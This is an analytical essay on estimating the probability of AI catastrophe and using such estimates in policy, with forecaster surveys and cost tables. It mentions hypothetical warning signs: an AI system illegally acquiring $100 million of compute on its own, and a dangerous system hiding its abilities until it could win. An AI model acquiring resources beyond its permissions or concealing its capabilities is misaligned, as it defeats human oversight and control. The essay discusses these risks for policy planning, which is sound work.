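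Probabilities can also help two people find what they disagree about. Suppose one puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 10%. If AI helped someone shut down a country's power grid for a day, the first might raise his estimate to 1%, and the second might raise hers only to 10.2%, because she had already expected such an attack. They can then discuss how likely such an attack is, which is a more specific question than the risk of catastrophe.

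These arguments show that probabilities for unique events make sense, which Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept, but not that a government should act on those probabilities. In Alexander's coin example, the same 50% probability leads to different decisions. Someone offered a bet on the biased coin should pay to see a few tosses first, but for the fair coin that would be a waste of money. Similarly, a government given an estimate of 5% needs to know whether more research could soon change it to 0.1% or 30%. If so, the government has more reason to pay for the research and to prefer measures it can reverse.

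However, ignorance is not a reason to assume that the risk is low. Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That figure depends on dividing the possibilities into two, but his main point is sound. People who find 50% absurd are relying on things they know, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. They then have to judge how far those facts apply to AI, which is harder than judging how far they apply to a new way of cracking walnuts.

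One reader made a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they could be confident about what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. They would presumably reply that people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make the risk any smaller.

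### What quiet years can show

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, raises a more technical objection. It argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not settle on one probability of AI catastrophe. Its main example is a disagreement between Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares it to an incoming asteroid. The essay argues that another year without a catastrophe, or even a thousand, would fit both comparisons equally well and so give neither side a reason to change its mind.

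How much a run of years without the event tells us about the risk depends on how likely that run was under each view. If one person believes the risk is a constant 0.1% a year and another believes it is a constant 10%, the chance of ten years without the event is 99% on the first view and 35% on the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower figure by nearly three to one, and a thousand would rule out the higher one.

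But few pessimists believe the risk is constant. Most think the danger starts only when AI reaches some level of ability, and the years before it does fit both views equally well.

| Years out of ten above the dangerous level | How strongly ten quiet years favour 0.1% over 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 1 |

The essay is therefore right about the years so far if current systems are below the dangerous level. Its claim about a thousand years holds only if AI never reaches that level, or if pessimists keep raising it. Pessimists can avoid moving the level by defining it in advance, for instance as AI that can do all the work of an AI company without human help. Years without a catastrophe after AI reached that level would count against their view.

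The essay also argues that the same event can lead people to opposite conclusions. Suppose a company's new model finds many previously unknown security flaws. A pessimist may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. An optimist may think that the scare will lead governments to act in time. Both reactions are reasonable, but the optimist has made a prediction that people can check. If governments have done nothing two years later, she should become more worried.

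The essay's remedy is for rival sides to agree beforehand on early signs of danger and on which way each sign should move their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources by itself. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 40% chance of this within five years and an optimist thinks there is a 4% chance. If it happened, it would favour the pessimist by ten to one, and if it didn't, that would favour the optimist by 1.6 to 1 (96% against 60%). The absence of three independent signs with the same probabilities would favour the optimist by about four to one. This works only if the pessimist expects some warning, because someone who thinks a dangerous system would hide its abilities until it could win would learn little from the absence of signs.

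The essay also objects that no finite period of observation can show that a loss is permanent, yet some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about deaths, as LEAP and AIRO do.

### Using a range of estimates

A policymaker can use these estimates without believing any of them is exact. She should ask each forecaster to state the event, the deadline, the reference class and the number of cases in it. She should also ask whether estimates from that class were accurate for cases left out of the calculation, and how much the estimate changes with another reasonable class. If a forecaster has no reference class, the policymaker may still give the number some weight as an opinion, but she shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

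She also needs to know what the forecaster assumed people would do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to deflect it, and if they were sure to succeed, the chance of extinction would be close to zero. Canceling the attempt because of that low number would be a mistake. A forecaster who gives a low estimate of AI risk may likewise have assumed that governments and companies will introduce strong safeguards.

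A single probability also doesn't show which disaster to prepare for. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. A government that accepted AIRO's 6% would still need to know how much of the risk comes from engineered viruses and how much from losing control of AI, because these require different safeguards.

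Smaller harms are easier to measure. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Experts also made forecasts about cybercrime that anyone can check within a few years. They predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, will reach $35 billion in 2028 if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly.

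Some forecasts also link a harm to abilities that researchers can already test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the risk would be about 3% without those abilities and 14% with them. A policymaker can have AI systems tested for those abilities and act on the result. Counts of smaller harms are less useful for estimating the risk of an AI takeover, which would have different causes.

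She can then compare policies across the whole range of estimates. The figures for these two policies are invented. Policy A costs $100 billion and reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. Policy B costs $10 trillion and halves the risk. The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people.

| Risk of catastrophe by 2050 | Policy A: cost per expected death prevented | Policy B: cost per expected death prevented |
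|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $12.5 million | $250 million |
| 0.5% | $250,000 | $5 million |
| 2% | $62,500 | $1.25 million |
| 10% | $12,500 | $250,000 |

AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million per death. By that standard, policy A is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.06%, so people who disagree about whether the risk is 0.5% or 10% can still agree on the policy. Policy B is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 1.1%. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly, so whether policy B is worthwhile depends heavily on the speed of progress. Forecasters can measure that speed much better than the risk of catastrophe, although they underestimated AI's progress in 2022.

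The effect of a policy can be as uncertain as the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that policy B halves the risk and a 40% chance that it increases it by half, perhaps by driving AI development into countries with fewer safeguards. On average, the policy would reduce the risk by only a tenth, so it would be worthwhile only if the risk is above about 5.7%. It would therefore be justified under Hubinger's estimate but not under the LEAP experts' 2%.

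The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a simpler calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he is unsure how worried to be, but that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would be worth doing because it would save over eight million lives on average. This calculation still depends on how large the risk is. If 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction is possible only if the risk is at least that large. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 1%, the reduction would save about 80,000 lives on average.

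Narayanan and Kapoor warn against such calculations when they include everyone who might ever be born. The stakes then become so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any cost, and they compare this reasoning to Pascal's argument for believing in God. The table avoids this problem by counting only people who would die in the catastrophe, and the more expensive policy is not justified at the lower probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) does count the loss of the future. In its economic model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might choose not to build the most powerful AI at all if some risk remained. The planner would accept the risk only if there were no limit to how much extra wealth could improve people's lives. No reference class can test that assumption, because it is about the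 value of wealth.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This is a good test at the low end of the range, but governments should also ask whether their policies would be enough if the risk were high. If the risk were 10%, policy A would be well worth adopting but would still leave a risk of 9%.

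Governments can prepare for the high end of the risk estimates without immediately adopting the most expensive measures. They could pass the necessary laws, decide how to check compliance, and specify which test results or incidents would trigger the measures. In the LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. If governments published their conditions for such orders in advance, companies could plan for them and critics could debate the evidence before an emergency.
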